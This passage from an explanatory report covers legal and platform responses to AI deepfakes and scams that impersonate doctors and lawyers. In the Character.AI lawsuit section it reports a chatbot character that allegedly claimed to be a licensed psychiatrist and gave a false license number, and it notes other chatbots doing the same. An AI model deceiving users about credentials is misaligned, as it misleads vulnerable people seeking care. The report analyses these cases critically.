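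In the spring of 2026 the American Medical Association proposed a legal framework for such cases in *AI-Generated Deepfakes*. The law would prohibit AI-generated or materially altered content that falsely conveys a doctor's endorsement, authorship or medical judgment and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient. Each kind of AI use would require the doctor's separate consent, and a blanket media release would not count. Advertisers would have to verify that consent before using a doctor's identity to market health products.

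Under the AMA's proposal, platforms would need a fast way for people to report medical deepfakes and have them removed. A federal agency could seek civil penalties, order corrections and publish an annual report on impersonation and takedowns. That report would be valuable because current figures come mostly from platforms, victims and companies that sell removal services. The AMA also wants to spare doctors the work of monitoring the internet for their own faces, which Leal and Saleem have had to do themselves or pay for.

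Fraudsters will not label their own deepfakes, so the proposal's labeling rule mainly gives regulators another reason to treat unlabeled ones as deceptive. Platforms may be unable to keep the required logs of how someone created a fake if that person made it elsewhere. The proposal also covers only AI-generated or altered content, so it might not apply to an impostor who reposts a doctor's genuine videos under a false account name.

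The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) prohibits impersonating governments, businesses and their officials or agents, whether or not the impersonator uses AI. Someone who falsely claims to work for a real law firm probably breaks the rule. It applies less clearly to a fake endorsement attributed to an individual doctor, because the doctor may not be acting for any business.

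When the FTC announced the rule, it asked whether the rule should also cover the impersonation of individuals and anyone who knowingly gives scammers the means to impersonate. It later announced an informal hearing on the proposal. The word "knowingly" matters to software companies because the maker of an ordinary image editor would not know about each misuse, while a site that sells ready-made fake bar cards would have trouble denying what they were for.

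Such laws restrict speech, which raises constitutional problems in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the main opinion treated lies told to obtain money or a job differently. A law against taking fees under a doctor's stolen name is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on every artificial video of a doctor, which could cover satire, criticism and clearly labeled teaching material. The AMA's test avoids most of this problem because it requires a false endorsement likely to mislead patients.

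### Chatbots that claim a license

Sometimes the fictitious professional is software. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create and talk to AI characters. One character, "Emilie", allegedly offered to perform psychiatric assessments and claimed seven years of practice. When asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she allegedly said yes and gave a false license number, according to the law firm Dechert. The character had more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April, according to the complaint.

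Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI under a licensing law that long predates chatbots and bars anyone without a license from claiming to have one. The complaint names the company as the defendant, not the user who made the character Emilie (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026). The state wants a court order to stop the characters from posing as medical professionals, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The company says its characters are fictional and every chat has prominent disclaimers.

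That defense is reasonable when someone chooses to act out a scene with a fictional doctor. It is weaker when a user asks directly about a license and the character gives a specific number, because the answer contradicts the disclaimer just when the user is trying to check. A company could train or filter its characters to answer such questions by saying that they are software and have no license, which would leave most role-playing untouched.

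A month after the lawsuit against one company, chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI still gave reporters false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted, Spotlight PA (2026) found. The state has set up a 12-member task force and a public form for reporting such bots. Searching the register would expose an invented number, but a user in distress is unlikely to do so.

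*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. A ban on AI therapy goes further than a ban on false license claims because it can also cover a chatbot that discloses that it is software. Whether this wider reach is worthwhile depends on how safe and useful such chatbots are, not on whether they deceive anyone about a credential.

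### Pursuing groups abroad

New laws do little against scammers police cannot reach. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an "all-out war" on immigration scammers. *DHS Plans “All-Out War” on Immigration Scammers as Fraud Complaints Double* (Roy and McSwane, 2026) reports that investigators were looking for web addresses, WhatsApp numbers and Zelle details that might identify the scammers. Over five years, people had filed more than 6,200 complaints with the FTC and reported losing at least $94.4 million, or about $15,000 per complaint on average.

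The department has powers that a bar association lacks, but it also carries out deportations, so a victim without secure legal status may not want to give it their name and address, even to recover $15,000. Bar associations and nonprofits can collect reports from such victims and give the department the payment details without the victims' names.

Payments can lead investigators to someone they can arrest. In November 2026, police in Doral, Florida, arrested a woman accused of posing as an immigration lawyer and collecting more than $2,600 from a New York man. She denied knowing where the money came from, according to Focal News' *Doral Woman Accused of Posing as Immigration Attorney* (2026). If the allegation is true, the arrest stopped one collector, but groups based abroad can recruit a replacement. Some of these groups now keep victims' original documents and harass the lawyers they impersonate,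 according to Castropé's *Acoso a abogados recrudece la nueva cara de la extorsión migratoria*.

AI developers can act against such groups before anyone is arrested. OpenAI banned the accounts behind "False Witness", and in July 2026 it reported banning another network that very likely operated from around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the scammers posed as police and made images of forged passports and legal notices. WhatsApp supplied the first lead, and OpenAI shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

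Account bans slow the scammers down and may help investigators connect separate frauds, but OpenAI gives no figures on how long the groups stayed away. In its February report, OpenAI says such groups may use several AI models. If one developer bans them, they can move to another or run a model on their own computers, where nobody can ban them. Some of the people typing the messages may be trafficking victims. OpenAI found references to debts, detention and escape attempts in the Poipet network's conversations, so arresting whoever sent the messages could punish someone the organizers forced to work there.
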